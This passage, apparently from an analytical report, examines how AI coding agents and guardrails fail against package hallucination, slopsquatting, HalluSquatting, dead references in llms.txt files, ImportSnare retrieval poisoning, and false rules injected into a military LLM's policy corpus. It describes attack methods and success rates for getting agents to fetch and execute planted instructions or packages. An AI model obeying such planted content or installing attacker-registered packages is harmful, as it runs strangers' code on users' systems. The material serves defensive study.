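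The number of new questions is only a rough measure of how much reviewing goes on, because people may keep correcting old answers while asking few new questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* points out that the count doesn't measure reading, answers or edits, and that the site still has an archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers.

Two studies differ on who is leaving question-and-answer forums. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that users with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven Stack Exchange communities, which found that committed regulars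 had barely changed their behaviour. But on the sites where AI answers questions best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half. The two studies covered different groups and may both be right. Either loss would leave a forum with fewer reviewers, immediately if experts leave and later if newcomers don't stay.

Neither study measured how long a bad answer survives. A small number of new posts could even make moderation easier, because each one stands out more. The danger is probably greater for new subjects. An old subject such as shell=True has years of warnings that compete with a false answer for the retriever's slots. A library released this year may have only a handful of threads, so one bad answer could reach the model with little to contradict it. Outdated answers in old threads are more likely to go uncorrected, because fewer visitors will be around to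 add that a once-safe protocol has become unsafe.

Stack Overflow disputes that it is in terminal decline. Its senior vice president of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), says developers now ask harder questions and visit the site to verify AI answers. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. The company has also launched a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents share knowledge and verify solutions. This could restore some of the lost reviewing. But Mukherjee and Hellendoorn had already warned that AI systems would write more and more of the discussions. If the agents that review a post and the guardrail that later retrieves it run on similar models, they may well miss the same mistakes.

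## Does looking a package up in a registry catch names that an AI made up?

Whether a package exists is a matter of fact, so a guardrail that checks a package registry doesn't have to judge advice, as it would with a forum. The lookup seems well suited to catching package hallucination, in which an AI model names a software package that doesn't exist.

Coding models name packages mainly in install commands, which download a package from a registry, and in import statements, which let a program use an installed package. Installing a package whose name a model invented normally fails. But anyone with an account can publish on PyPI and npm, so an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and publish malware under it, an attack known as slopsquatting. People or AI agents who follow the model will then install the malware.

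The software developer Andrew Nesbitt writes in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) that Seth Larson, a security specialist at the Python Software Foundation, suggested the word "slopsquatting" to him in April 2025. Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. The word combines "slop", slang for low-quality AI output, with "typosquatting", the older practice of registering misspelled versions of popular package names. The security researcher Bar Lanyado had already described the attack in 2023.

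### The existence check

The obvious guardrail extracts every package name from a model's code, looks each one up, and blocks or revises the code if the registry has no record. It catches every invented name as long as nobody has registered any of them. Once somebody has registered a share s of the invented names,

catch rate = 1 − s.

Suppose a model invents 1,000 package names, all equally often. If none are registered, the guardrail catches all of them. If attackers register 10, the catch rate falls to 99%, and if they register 300, it falls to 70%.

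Even a 99% catch rate overstates the protection, because the check catches none of the names that an attacker has already registered. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) points out that a command to install an unregistered package returns an error and does no harm. The 990 names that the guardrail catches in the example were therefore harmless that day, and only the 10 that it approves could have delivered malware.

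In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues therefore call checking names against a list of known packages an "ineffective" defence. In *Package Hallucinations* (2025), they call it a common and particularly dangerous misconception that such a check can fully prevent these attacks.

The check still has some value because it spares the user a failed installation and gives the model a chance to correct itself. It also keeps invented names out of code and instructions that other people may follow months later, when someone may have registered those names.

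The formula assumes that a model invents every name equally often, which is unrealistic. A more accurate version counts mentions instead of names. If pᵢ is name i's share of all mentions of invented names, then s is the sum of pᵢ over the registered names. An attacker who registers a few frequently repeated names can raise s far more than one who registers many rare names.

### How often models invent names

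Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement, and their figures are still the best known. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They took package names from install commands and also asked each model which packages the task needed, which produced 2.23 million names. Of these, 19.7% were missing from January 2024 copies of the PyPI and npm lists. Counting repeats once, the models had invented 205,474 names. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of their package names and open models invented 21.7%.

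Models often repeated the names they invented. The researchers took 500 prompts that had each produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. A repeated name is more worth registering, because an attacker can expect future users to receive it too. However, 81% of the invented names came from only one model, so most would have reached only that model's users.

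These were models such as GPT-4 and CodeLlama, which are now outdated. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries. The table gives the percentage of package mentions that used invented names.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
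| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 |

Each model invented at least one package name in between 2.15% and 3.39% of its responses. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five models with public weights, did about as well as the others, so the large gap between commercial and open models has closed at this level. But the lowest rate for the two languages together, 3.63%, is no better than the 3.59% that Spracklen and colleagues measured for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024.

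That comparison is rough because Churilov extracted names from import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues asked the models to list packages. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates look too low.

Counting invented names is error-prone. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. The largest correction concerned Python packages that have one name for installation and another for use in a program. The image library Pillow, for example, appears in programs as PIL, and a naive count treats PIL as an invention. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a similar problem with modules that come with Python itself. Counting those modules as invented would have raised the measured rate by 7.6 percentage points. A guardrail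 that makes either mistake will block correct code.

Small models still do much worse. The eight models in that study, some with only 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters, invented 24.7% of their Python packages on average. Churilov warns that the results for the five newer models may not apply to smaller or older models that people still use.

### Does search solve the problem?

A model that can look up real packages before it writes code should invent fewer package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, retrieval cut the average rate of invented names from 24.7% to 11.5%. Spracklen and colleagues had earlier given two open models short descriptions of relevant packages, drawn from the 20,000 most popular on PyPI. The rate fell from 16.1% to 12.2% for one model and from 26.3% to 13.4% for the other. Even with retrieval, on average at least one in nine package mentions was an invented name.

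These models were fairly weak and worked from a prepared collection of package information. A current agent that can search the web and try again after an error might do far better. Churilov accepts that retrieval could eliminate made-up names but did not test any agents, and there is still no good published rate for how often such agents make up package names.

Searching an entire registry has the same weakness as the existence check. Once an attacker has registered an invented name, the search can return the attacker's package as a genuine result. The collection that Spracklen and colleagues used was safer against this attack because a newly registered package would not have been popular enough to be included.

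Training can fail in a similar way. Churilov describes a newer method that trains models to stop inventing names and uses the registry to decide which names are real. If an attacker has registered an invented name, the method treats it as real.

### How many invented names does anyone register?

Churilov also measured s. The five models produced their answers in late April 2026, and when Churilov checked the registries in November, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 distinct names the models invented, or 1.1%. An existence check would therefore still have caught about 98.9% of the names.

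One of the 25 had carried malware, which npm removed, and two were empty packages. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register names to stop attackers from registering them, so not all 25 can be counted as attacks.

A list of the names that all five models had invented was accidentally public for about six months, which provided a partial test of whether attackers look for such names. Somebody registered 1 of the 104 listed names that survived later checks and 24 of the 2,178 names that had never been listed, which is about the same rate. However, the test could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%, and few people may have noticed the list, whose archived copy had 20 downloads.

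The 1.1% figure counts each name once, but models invent some names far more often than others. The 104 shared names make up less than 5% of the distinct invented names, but Churilov's counts imply that they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. If attackers registered all 104, an existence check would catch only 58% of those mentions. Attackers could not register them all, because four are in a part of npm that belongs to an existing organisation and PyPI refuses to register some others. The share of mentions that the check could miss is therefore below 42%, but it may still be many times the current rate.

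The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the experiment began. The registries had already removed the malware. npm had replaced 13 of the packages with harmless placeholders, so a check that the name exists would approve them. The other ten were gone from PyPI, so the check would catch them unless a name became available and somebody registered it again.

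### Real packages that are the wrong ones

An existence check can fail even without an attacker. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of made-up packages, and all four existed on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The user wanted tabula-py, while tabula formats text tables and had its last release in November 2012. A guardrail that checks only whether tabula exists will approve the wrong package.

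Raj and Sahu built a guardrail for a coding agent that tries to catch such cases. It first looks up each package name on PyPI. If the package exists, a classifier estimates from the name and the public record whether it is suspicious. When the guardrail flags a name, the model has to try again, and after repeated failures a larger model takes over.

Raj and Sahu tested the guardrail on 300 programming requests, including about 105 designed to make the model invent package names. The main model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. After all the retries, 76% of the requests ended in code that the guardrail accepted. In a larger set of 385 runs, the guardrail checked 823 package names and flagged 179, of which 89 did not exist and 90 did. Raj and Sahu conclude that checking only whether packages exist would have caught only half of the problem.

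That conclusion probably overstates the number of dangerous names. Of the 90 flags on existing packages, 54 were for six names, including pil and tabula, which correct programs use to import well-known packages with different install names. Many of those flags may have been false alarms like those Churilov had to remove. The code would run if the user had installed the right package, but a user or agent who tried to install pil would get the wrong one.

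The researchers partly foresaw this problem and gave the guardrail a list of 24 known mismatches between install and import names. The guardrail consults the list only if the first lookup finds nothing. They chose this order to make it harder for an attacker to register one of the import names and have the guardrail treat the package as the well-known original, but it also means that correct uses of pil still go to the classifier.

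The classifier addresses the central weakness because it can reject a package that exists. But 82% of its decision signal came from two facts: the number of maintainers and whether the package linked to GitHub, the code-sharing site. Spracklen and colleagues warn in their 2025 article that attackers can create convincing documentation and code repositories for a malicious package. A classifier that performs well on neglected or carelessly made packages may do worse against a careful attacker. Waiting periods and approved lists are stricter than checking that a package exists, but they also have drawbacks.

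### The researchers' demonstrations

In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado describes the first well-known test on a public registry. While at Lasso Security, he noticed that models recommended a nonexistent Python package for working with Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He uploaded an empty package under that name, and a second dummy package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners.

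According to Lanyado, the empty package received more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months. Installation instructions in a repository for research by the Chinese company Alibaba also recommended it. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a lower count of more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and says the cause of the downloads is unclear. The name closely resembles that of a real tool, so many people could have guessed it without help from a model. The test shows that many users will install a package under a mistaken name, but it doesn't show how many of them were following AI advice, and none of the known downloaders was a guardrail.

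In October 2025, somebody added 47 AI-generated "skills" to a public GitHub repository. A skill is a set of instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. At least two of these skills included instructions to run react-codeshift, an npm package that did not exist. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen explains the name as a mixture of the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

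Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, found the name while searching GitHub for commands that pointed to missing packages, and registered it on 14 January 2026 to keep it from attackers. By then, 237 repositories contained the instruction, none of them a large or popular project. Almost all were copies of the first one, and one user had copied it into more than 30 of their own. The count therefore shows how widely people copied a single mistake without checking it, not how often models invented the name.

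Eriksen's package, which contained nothing harmful, had about 74 downloads on its first day. This is normal for a new package because scanners and registry copies fetch it automatically. It had 12 more over the next five days. Eriksen attributes these to AI agents following the skill, because downloads of unused packages usually drop to zero. This is a reasonable guess, but 12 is a small number, and download counts do not show who or what made the requests.

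An existence check can catch a made-up name only until somebody registers it. Before 14 January, a guardrail could have caught the name in any of the 237 repositories with a single lookup. Since then, the name has passed the same lookup. Other files can also preserve a name until somebody claims it. Researchers found unclaimed references in llms.txt files on 120 domains, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*.

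Models invent the names of skills as well as packages. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that models repeated the same invented names up to 7.8 times in 10 and that different model families often produced the same ones. In one experiment with seven configurations, the 500 most common names accounted for 57% of the invented recommendations. The researchers then published a harmless skill under a name that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had repeatedly invented. Claude Code recommended the skill when they repeated the original request in an isolated test environment.

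### HalluSquatting

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues tested the most serious version of the attack in July 2026 and called it adversarial HalluSquatting. It involves invented repository addresses and skill names, not packages on PyPI or npm. Users often ask an assistant to download a project by its short name, so the assistant has to supply the owner's name. The models invented the owner for 92% of recently popular repositories.

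The researchers planted instructions at addresses or under skill names that models tended to invent, then measured whether real AI products fetched and carried out those instructions. The products were coding assistants and general AI assistants, so this is indirect evidence about guardrails.

The researchers ran eight tests of 20 trials each on coding assistants, including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The published results add up to 89 trials out of 160 in which the assistants fetched the planted repository, and 55 (34%) in which they carried out the instructions. The success rate ranged from 20% to 65% depending on the product and test. The attack succeeded in more than half of the trials where an assistant fetched the wrong repository, so the invented address removed much of the protection.

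The three general assistants, OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, did worse. Across ten tests of 10 trials each, they fetched the planted skill and followed its instructions in 90 of the 100 trials. The attack's lowest success rate in any test was 40%. Success meant misusing the assistant's tools in some tests and running code on the user's computer in others.

There were few trials, and the researchers chose targets for which the models made predictable mistakes, so the results don't estimate how often an ordinary request would lead to an attack. But several of the models were recent, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Codex, and the products could use the internet, which alone did not prevent the mistake. An existence check would not have stopped these attacks either, because the planted repositories and skills existed.

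HalluSquatting is a demonstration against real products, not a record of criminal attacks. Spira and colleagues notified the affected companies before publication and removed details that attackers could copy directly.

### Have criminals used slopsquatting?

A campaign in August 2026 looked like the first large criminal case of slopsquatting. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reports that attackers published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. As soon as a project imported them, the packages infected Windows, macOS and Linux computers with one program that gave the attackers remote control and another that stole data. The article's title presents the packages as exploiting AI hallucinations, and its summary describes their names as plausible in the way that AI-invented names are.

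Slopsquatting, however, means registering a name that models tend to produce, not just a plausible one. If the attackers generated the names at random, models would rarely suggest any of them, and most victims would have to find the packages some other way. Publishing hundreds of packages might still match a few names that models invent, but that would be closer to ordinary malware spam.

Churilov's data offer a rough test, because the six-month monitoring period included August. Of the 536 npm names that the five models had invented, only three appeared as new registrations by November. The campaign can therefore account for at most three of them, unless npm removed other packages without leaving a trace. This doesn't rule out slopsquatting, because different models or questions would have produced different names, but it doesn't support the idea that the attackers had collected names that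 AI models often invent. The campaign shouldn't be called slopsquatting until someone shows that models were suggesting the campaign's packages.

A guardrail that checks only whether a package exists would have approved all of the packages while they were on npm, whether a model had invented their names or an attacker had chosen them at random.

Another possible case comes from OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages. An episode of its show uses an npm package with 168,000 downloads as an example of how attackers exploit invented names. Someone had reported the package, but it was still available when the episode appeared. The download count is high enough to make the case worth investigating, but it doesn't measure how many people or agents installed the package on a model's advice.

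The malicious npm package that Churilov found is a third candidate. A model had made up its name before anyone registered it, and the registry later recorded the package as malware. This is better evidence than a plausible name alone, but the person who registered the package may have chosen the name for some other reason.

Even an official malware record does not prove a criminal was responsible. OpenSourceMalware reports that researchers seeking bug bounties accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to the public OSV database between October 2024 and January 2025. Many of the 23 older names with a malware history are also ambiguous, because a model may have learned them from old code or reports about the malware. In that case, the attack came before the model's suggestion.

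Confirming a criminal case would require evidence that a model was inventing the name before it was registered, that the attacker chose the name for that reason, and that somebody installed the package because of a model. None of these cases has all three. Criminals do publish malware on registries, and researchers have shown that people and agents will fetch things under invented names, but the evidence that criminals have deliberately published malware under names invented by models is still weak.

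Registries' logs of failed requests could help settle the question, because they list the missing packages that people and agents have tried to install. A burst of failed requests for a name shortly before an attacker registered it would be strong evidence. Nesbitt and Larson were discussing these logs when they came up with the word "slopsquatting". Nesbitt has since heard people call the logs "toxic waste", because an attacker could also use them to choose which names to register.

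## What happens when agents follow documentation that is false or out of date?

A wrong package name can come from a company's own documentation as well as from a model, and an AI agent has little reason to doubt that documentation. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents and assistants, so it applies only indirectly to guardrails. But a guardrail that checked an agent's plans against a supplier's documentation would depend on the same pages.

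### Genuine instructions that lead nowhere

In August 2026, Alon Hertz of the company Pandex reported on llms.txt files published by large technology firms, defence contractors and Fortune 500 companies. The podcast AI Security Ops lists the report as "Data Became Code: AI Agents Installed Unowned Packages Inside Fortune 500s". Hertz searched the files for packages and web domains that nobody had registered. Of 6,214 live domains, 120 (about 2%) had a file that named at least one unregistered package or domain. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, reports that those 120 files contained 227 install commands.

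TechRadar puts the total number of files in the study at 8,265, while Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* puts it at 8,565 and reports 237 dead references. With either total, only a small minority of the files had the problem.

The companies had published these files themselves, and no attacker had altered them. Heaton lists some ordinary ways a name can end up without an owner: a developer renames or abandons a project, a writer makes a typo, or an AI model helping to draft the documentation invents a name. Only the last leads to slopsquatting in the strict sense.

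Some of the dead references were to websites, including expired domains and abandoned addresses at hosting companies. Installation instructions sometimes tell the reader to download a script from a website and run it immediately. If the domain expires, whoever registers it next controls what the script does. A guardrail that looks up names in package registries would miss this, because the command doesn't name a package.

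Hertz then registered some of the unclaimed package names and uploaded harmless packages that reported when someone installed them. According to Hertz, the first report arrived within four minutes from inside a Fortune 500 company (三村, 2026, *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*). A second Fortune 500 company followed within the hour, and TechRadar mentions a few dozen more after that. The packages also recorded which program had started the installation. Heaton names the coding agents Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

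This is better evidence than the download counts in the earlier tests with invented names, because a scanner or registry copy wouldn't normally look like a coding agent installing a package.

### Was anyone harmed?

According to 三村, Hertz's packages took no data and did not stay on the computers or spread. The test therefore showed that a stranger's code could run inside these companies, but not what a criminal could have reached from there. An agent in an isolated container with no passwords would have sent the same report as one with access to a company's live systems. Hertz withheld the companies' names while the companies fixed the problem, so outsiders can't check which ones were involved.

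The reports count only successful installations. An agent would have left no trace if its user refused permission or a guardrail stopped it, so "a few dozen" could be most of the agents that came across the commands or a tiny fraction of them.

An installation report also can't show which page the agent had read, because the same unregistered package name may appear in a company's manual or an old tutorial. Hertz partly addressed this problem with a separate test of five model configurations and two command-line agents. In some cases, an agent given only the supplier's name found the official documentation by itself and installed an unregistered package named there. The test shows that this can happen, but not how often.

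The closest thing to a real attack involved Clerk, a company that provides login services. Clerk's documentation for agents told them to run a tool by its command name. If the tool isn't already on the user's computer, the npm program that runs such commands fetches the package of that name from the registry. Somebody unconnected with Clerk had registered a package under that name, and it sent details about the computer to an outside server. 三村 reports that Clerk corrected the documentation to specify the genuine package.

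Tom's Hardware says that in this case someone had already used the trick with real malware. The package was real, but no victim is confirmed to have installed it because of Clerk's documentation. It's also unclear why its owner chose the name. A package that only collects details about a computer could be the work of a researcher looking for a bug bounty.

### How many agents read these files?

Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found that 97% of llms.txt files never get read. AI agents acting for users, together with the tools that serve them, made up 10.5% of the recorded traffic, behind website auditing tools and ordinary search crawlers. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, cites another study in which Semrush watched one site's logs for two months and saw no visits from the main AI crawlers.

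A dead reference in a file that nobody opens is harmless, so Hertz's 120 files probably overstate the number of dangerous ones. However, Ahrefs surveyed a broad range of websites, while Hertz chose large companies, and agents have more reason to consult their documentation. Crawler visits are also a poor measure of this risk, because crawlers collect pages for later use, while a coding agent may need to open the file only once, just before it installs something.

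Companies have good reasons to keep publishing the files anyway. specification.website's *llms.txt* notes that documentation platforms such as Mintlify and GitBook generate one by default and that a testing tool in Google's Chrome browser now checks for one. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 of the files in August 2026 and found that a plugin had generated two thirds of them. A dead name can go unnoticed for a long time in a file that software writes and only other software reads.

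An intruder could also change a genuine file. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) examined 736 hosting and infrastructure companies, found that 110 publish an llms.txt file, and concluded that none of the 110 had a control that would detect a change. That conclusion may be too strong, because an outside auditor can see that a file has no digital signature but can't easily tell whether the company monitors it internally. webhosting.today knew of no tampered file as of 22 June 2026. Common Crawl has since found a few files that contain prompt injections, but the sites' owners could have written those.

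### Would a person have done better?

Heaton argues that mistakes like these were always harmless when people read the documentation, because a developer who tries to install a missing package gets an error and looks for the right one. But an agent runs the command and may execute whatever a stranger has uploaded.

An install command with a mistaken package name produces an error while the name is unregistered, but installs a stranger's package once a stranger has registered it. This happens whether an agent or a developer runs the command. Lanyado's empty package, registered under a mistaken name, had thousands of downloads, and people probably made many of them.

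A person has a better chance than an agent of noticing that something looks wrong. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) explains that old attacks on package names become worse with agents because no human glances at the name. Agents also work faster and may repeat the same installation in many places. But a typical user who approves an agent's commands may not look closely either. Heaton quotes Hertz as saying that "agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them", and that their human supervisors don't either.

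A guardrail could easily make the same mistake if it approves an install command whenever the package exists and the supplier's documentation recommends it. Once Hertz had registered one of the names, the command to install that package would have passed both checks. A record of when the package first appeared and who published it would have been more useful than either check.

### Fake documentation and a stolen wallet

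Criminals can also write the documentation themselves. The people behind the fake Solana programming interface that Netcraft described posted documentation for it on GitHub, Postman (a site where developers share and test programming interfaces), Stack Exchange and the blogging site Medium. They didn't need to break into any of these sites, because all of them let users publish.

In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT for help with a bot for Pump.fun, a service for creating and trading Solana-based tokens. ChatGPT's code used a fake interface. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that the code sent the wallet's private key, the secret that controls the money in it, to a fraudulent site. *I never expected that AI would steal my wallet* (Azuma, 2024) adds that the trader had connected a main wallet instead of one set aside for testing. The thief emptied the main wallet within 30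 minutes, and the trader lost about $2,500.

Early reports suggested that the model had learned the address in training. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, drew attention to the case, and a warning about malicious code in training data followed. In an article, Azuma also asks whether people can trust AI once its training data is contaminated.

Retrieval is the simplest explanation and has the better evidence. According to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, the trader's screenshot includes a "sources" section, which suggests that ChatGPT used its new search feature to find the site. The list of sources is direct evidence that a web search took place, though it's unclear which page ChatGPT found. Training could still have played a part, since a model might favour a search result whose name appeared in its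 training data.

The remedy depends on how ChatGPT got the address. If it found the address by searching, removing the fake pages from search results would protect later users at once. If the model had learned the address in training, it might keep recommending the site even after every page about it was gone. A later audit called Scam2Prompt looked for scam addresses in model-written code in general, not for the cause of this loss.

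In this case, the victim was a person using a chatbot, and no guardrail is known to have consulted the fake documentation. A guardrail that consulted it might well have approved the code, because the code did what the documentation described. A guardrail could have caught the theft more reliably by ignoring the documentation and checking what the code sent. Software that trades cryptocurrency can usually use a private key without sending it off the user's computer, so code that sends the key to any website deserves a warning, even if the website is well documented.

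The amount comes from the victim's own report, and a single loss is little evidence of how common such thefts are. But criminals have continued to use chatbots to reach people who hold cryptocurrency. Sophos' *Threat hunt uncovers AI-lured crypto wallet theft* (2026) describes a person who followed a malicious link from ChatGPT while trying to connect a hardware wallet, a device that stores keys. The person completed what looked like a normal login step, which gave the thief the wallet's credentials. The link led to a false login page instead of false documentation, but the weakness was similar because ChatGPT passed on a page that a criminal had prepared. The attack left no malware on the computer for a scanner to find.

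### Documentation that promotes an attacker's package

The Solana case shows that false documentation can cause a loss, but we need an experiment to estimate how often a model will follow it. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) tested whether documentation could make coding models replace a popular library with a package an attacker had chosen. The attack targeted models that consulted a database of code examples before answering, not guardrails.

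Without such a database, a model almost always recommends famous packages. When the researchers asked for a machine-learning package 100 times, DeepSeek-V3 chose the same one every time and GPT-4o chose it 98 times. An unknown malicious package would therefore be unlikely to appear in a model's code unless something in the prompt recommended it.

The researchers added poisoned documents to the database, and the system retrieved ten documents for each programming request. They chose the poisoned documents without using the requests in the final test, so the attacker didn't need to know what users would ask. An attack succeeded only if the model's code imported the attacker's package, not if the model just mentioned it in a comment or explanation. This is a stricter measure than many studies of question answering use.

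Ye and colleagues report success rates of over 50% for popular libraries such as the charting tools matplotlib and seaborn, but these are among their best results. They tested 21 attacker-chosen names on six models, not counting the small model they had used to prepare the attack. The success rate was over 50% in only 12 of the 126 combinations and averaged 21% across all of them. The table gives averages calculated from their results for each model and programming language.

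| Model | Python, 12 names | Rust, 5 names | JavaScript, 4 names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% | 17% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 41% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 32% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | 68% | 12% |

Results varied widely between models even for the same library. The attack on matplotlib succeeded in 68% of requests with GPT-4o mini but only 3% with GPT-4 Turbo. No model was consistently safe or unsafe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than GPT-4o on Python but much worse on Rust, which Ye and colleagues attribute to weak safety training for Rust packages. An operator who tested a guardrail's model in only one language could therefore misjudge its safety in another.

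Some of the percentages are based on very few requests. Every result for seaborn is a multiple of one fifteenth, so that library probably had only 15 test requests, and its highest rate of 53% would be eight successes. One success more or fewer would change the rate by almost seven percentage points. All of these models are also several generations old.

The attack depended heavily on the retriever. In the main tests, the attacker prepared the documents with the same retrieval model that the victim used. When the researchers tried three other retrievers on three Python packages, with GPT-4o mini writing the code, the average success rate fell from 35% to about 9%, and four of the nine combinations had no successes. An outsider who doesn't know which retriever a guardrail uses would probably succeed much less often than the attacker in the main tests. Ye and colleagues also concede that rerankers,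 which they didn't test, may weaken the attack.

Retrieving more documents did not reduce the effect of the poisoned ones. For matplotlib, the success rate was 34% with five retrieved documents, 27% with ten and 36% with twenty. This is probably because the share of poisoned documents stayed at about three quarters each time.

### What 0.01% means

Ye and colleagues also report that the attack can succeed when poisoned documents make up as little as 0.01% of the database. When they varied the number of poisoned documents about matplotlib, success began to rise at about this level.

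The same documents made up about 3% of everything in the database that mentioned matplotlib, which is the more informative figure, as it was in the question-answering attacks. By the same rough ratio, the main matplotlib test, which poisoned 0.15% of the database, poisoned about 45% of the relevant documents. The attack therefore had some effect with far less than a majority of the relevant documents poisoned, but its success rates were higher when a large share of them were.

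Planting 3% of the public documentation for a library as popular as matplotlib would take a lot of material. But a company's private collection might hold only a few dozen documents about a less common library, so one or two planted ones could make up 3%. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment didn't include a collection that small.

The researchers also tested a basic version of the attack, in which they made no special effort to rank highly in the search. With GPT-4o mini, it succeeded in an average of 13% of Python requests, compared with 33% for the full attack. The basic version may better indicate the effect of ordinary misleading documentation, whose author has never studied the system that will retrieve it.

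### What a check might notice

One of the attacker's package names contained the word "malware", yet between 20% and 53% of the responses still imported it, depending on the model. Misspelled names were generally imported less often, apparently because the models corrected the spelling. Human programmers tend to have the opposite problem, since they often miss a misspelling but would probably stop at the word "malware".

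Translating the Python requests for DeepSeek-V3 also raised the average attack success rate, from 17% in English to about 30% in Chinese and 34% in French. The retriever found fewer poisoned documents for the translated requests, so the model must have followed the ones it did receive more often. A guardrail tested only in English could be less reliable for people who use other languages.

Tools that look for flaws in code would probably miss the attack. For three of the Python libraries, Ye and colleagues compared code written with poisoned documents to code written with clean ones. Standard analysis tools found no significant difference in security problems or overall quality. The danger is in the package that the code imports, but the tools examined only the code the model wrote.

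The researchers also used DeepSeek-V3 as a guardrail to look for suspicious material. It detected some attacks, and it did better with the full prompt than with the model's finished answer. One likely reason is that the prompt contains the documents that recommend the package, while the answer may contain only a single unfamiliar import. But checking every full prompt costs more, and the researchers considered the detection rates too low to solve the problem.

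They also misled two commercial coding assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in individual demonstrations, but gave no success rates because large-scale testing was difficult. Coding assistants often take their context from files in the user's own project, so a poisoned example that a developer has copied into the project can reach them without a web search. Some of the code the models wrote included a comment calling the attacker's package the safer choice. Such a comment could alert a careful reviewer to an unfamiliar package or persuade a hurried one to approve it.

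## What happens when the checker's own rules or reference files are poisoned?

An operator's own rulebook is harder to corrupt than public documentation because an outsider first needs write access. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) tested what happens once an attacker has that access. Their study is the most direct evidence about poisoned safety rules, but they measured whether false rules reached an AI model's prompt, not whether the model obeyed them.

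### One false rule among 61

The target was a simulated military system in which a language model, Llama 3.2, turns an operator's command into orders for three drones, two ground vehicles and a robot guarding a checkpoint. Its guidance corpus holds 60 policy rules, 20 each on workflow, rules of engagement and the vehicles' capabilities. For each command, a retriever picks the three best-matching rules and puts them in the model's prompt along with live data about the vehicles.

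*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) introduced the system in April, three months before the attack study. In its example of why the system needs rules, an operator orders every vehicle to the east gate, but a rule requires at least one vehicle at each gate, so the model should not send them all. A "judge", which is the same model with a different prompt, checks the decision against the rules before the vehicles act.

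The judge is a guardrail, but the April design assumed that every rule in the corpus was genuine. If a false rule required the model to empty three of the gates, the judge would probably receive the same rule and find that the decision complied with it.

In the attack study, the attacker could add rules but could not change the existing ones, read the operator's commands or alter the model. The attacker knew which embedding model the system used and how it categorised its rules. When the attacker added one false rule (1 of 61 rules, or 1.6%), the retriever included it in the prompt for 17 of 20 test commands. Five false rules (5 of 65, or 7.7%) filled an average of 2.65 of the prompt's three slots for retrieved rules. Adding more, up to 20, made little difference because the slots were already nearly full.

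As in the question-answering attacks, the share of slots matters more than the share of the corpus. But all 20 commands concerned guarding the same site, which favoured the attacker because a single false rule could be relevant to most of them. One false rule would probably reach far fewer prompts in a system whose commands covered many unrelated subjects. The sample is also small, and with 17 successes in 20, the true rate for commands of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

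### Did the false rules change any decisions?

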